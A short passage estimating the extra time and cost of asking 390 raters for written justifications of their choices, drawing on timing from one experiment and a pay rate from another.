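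Asking raters for written justifications would cost little. In the experiment by Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, justifications added about 44 seconds to each answer. If 390 raters justified 20 choices each, the extra 95 hours or so would cost roughly £860 at the rate Arzberger and colleagues paid.
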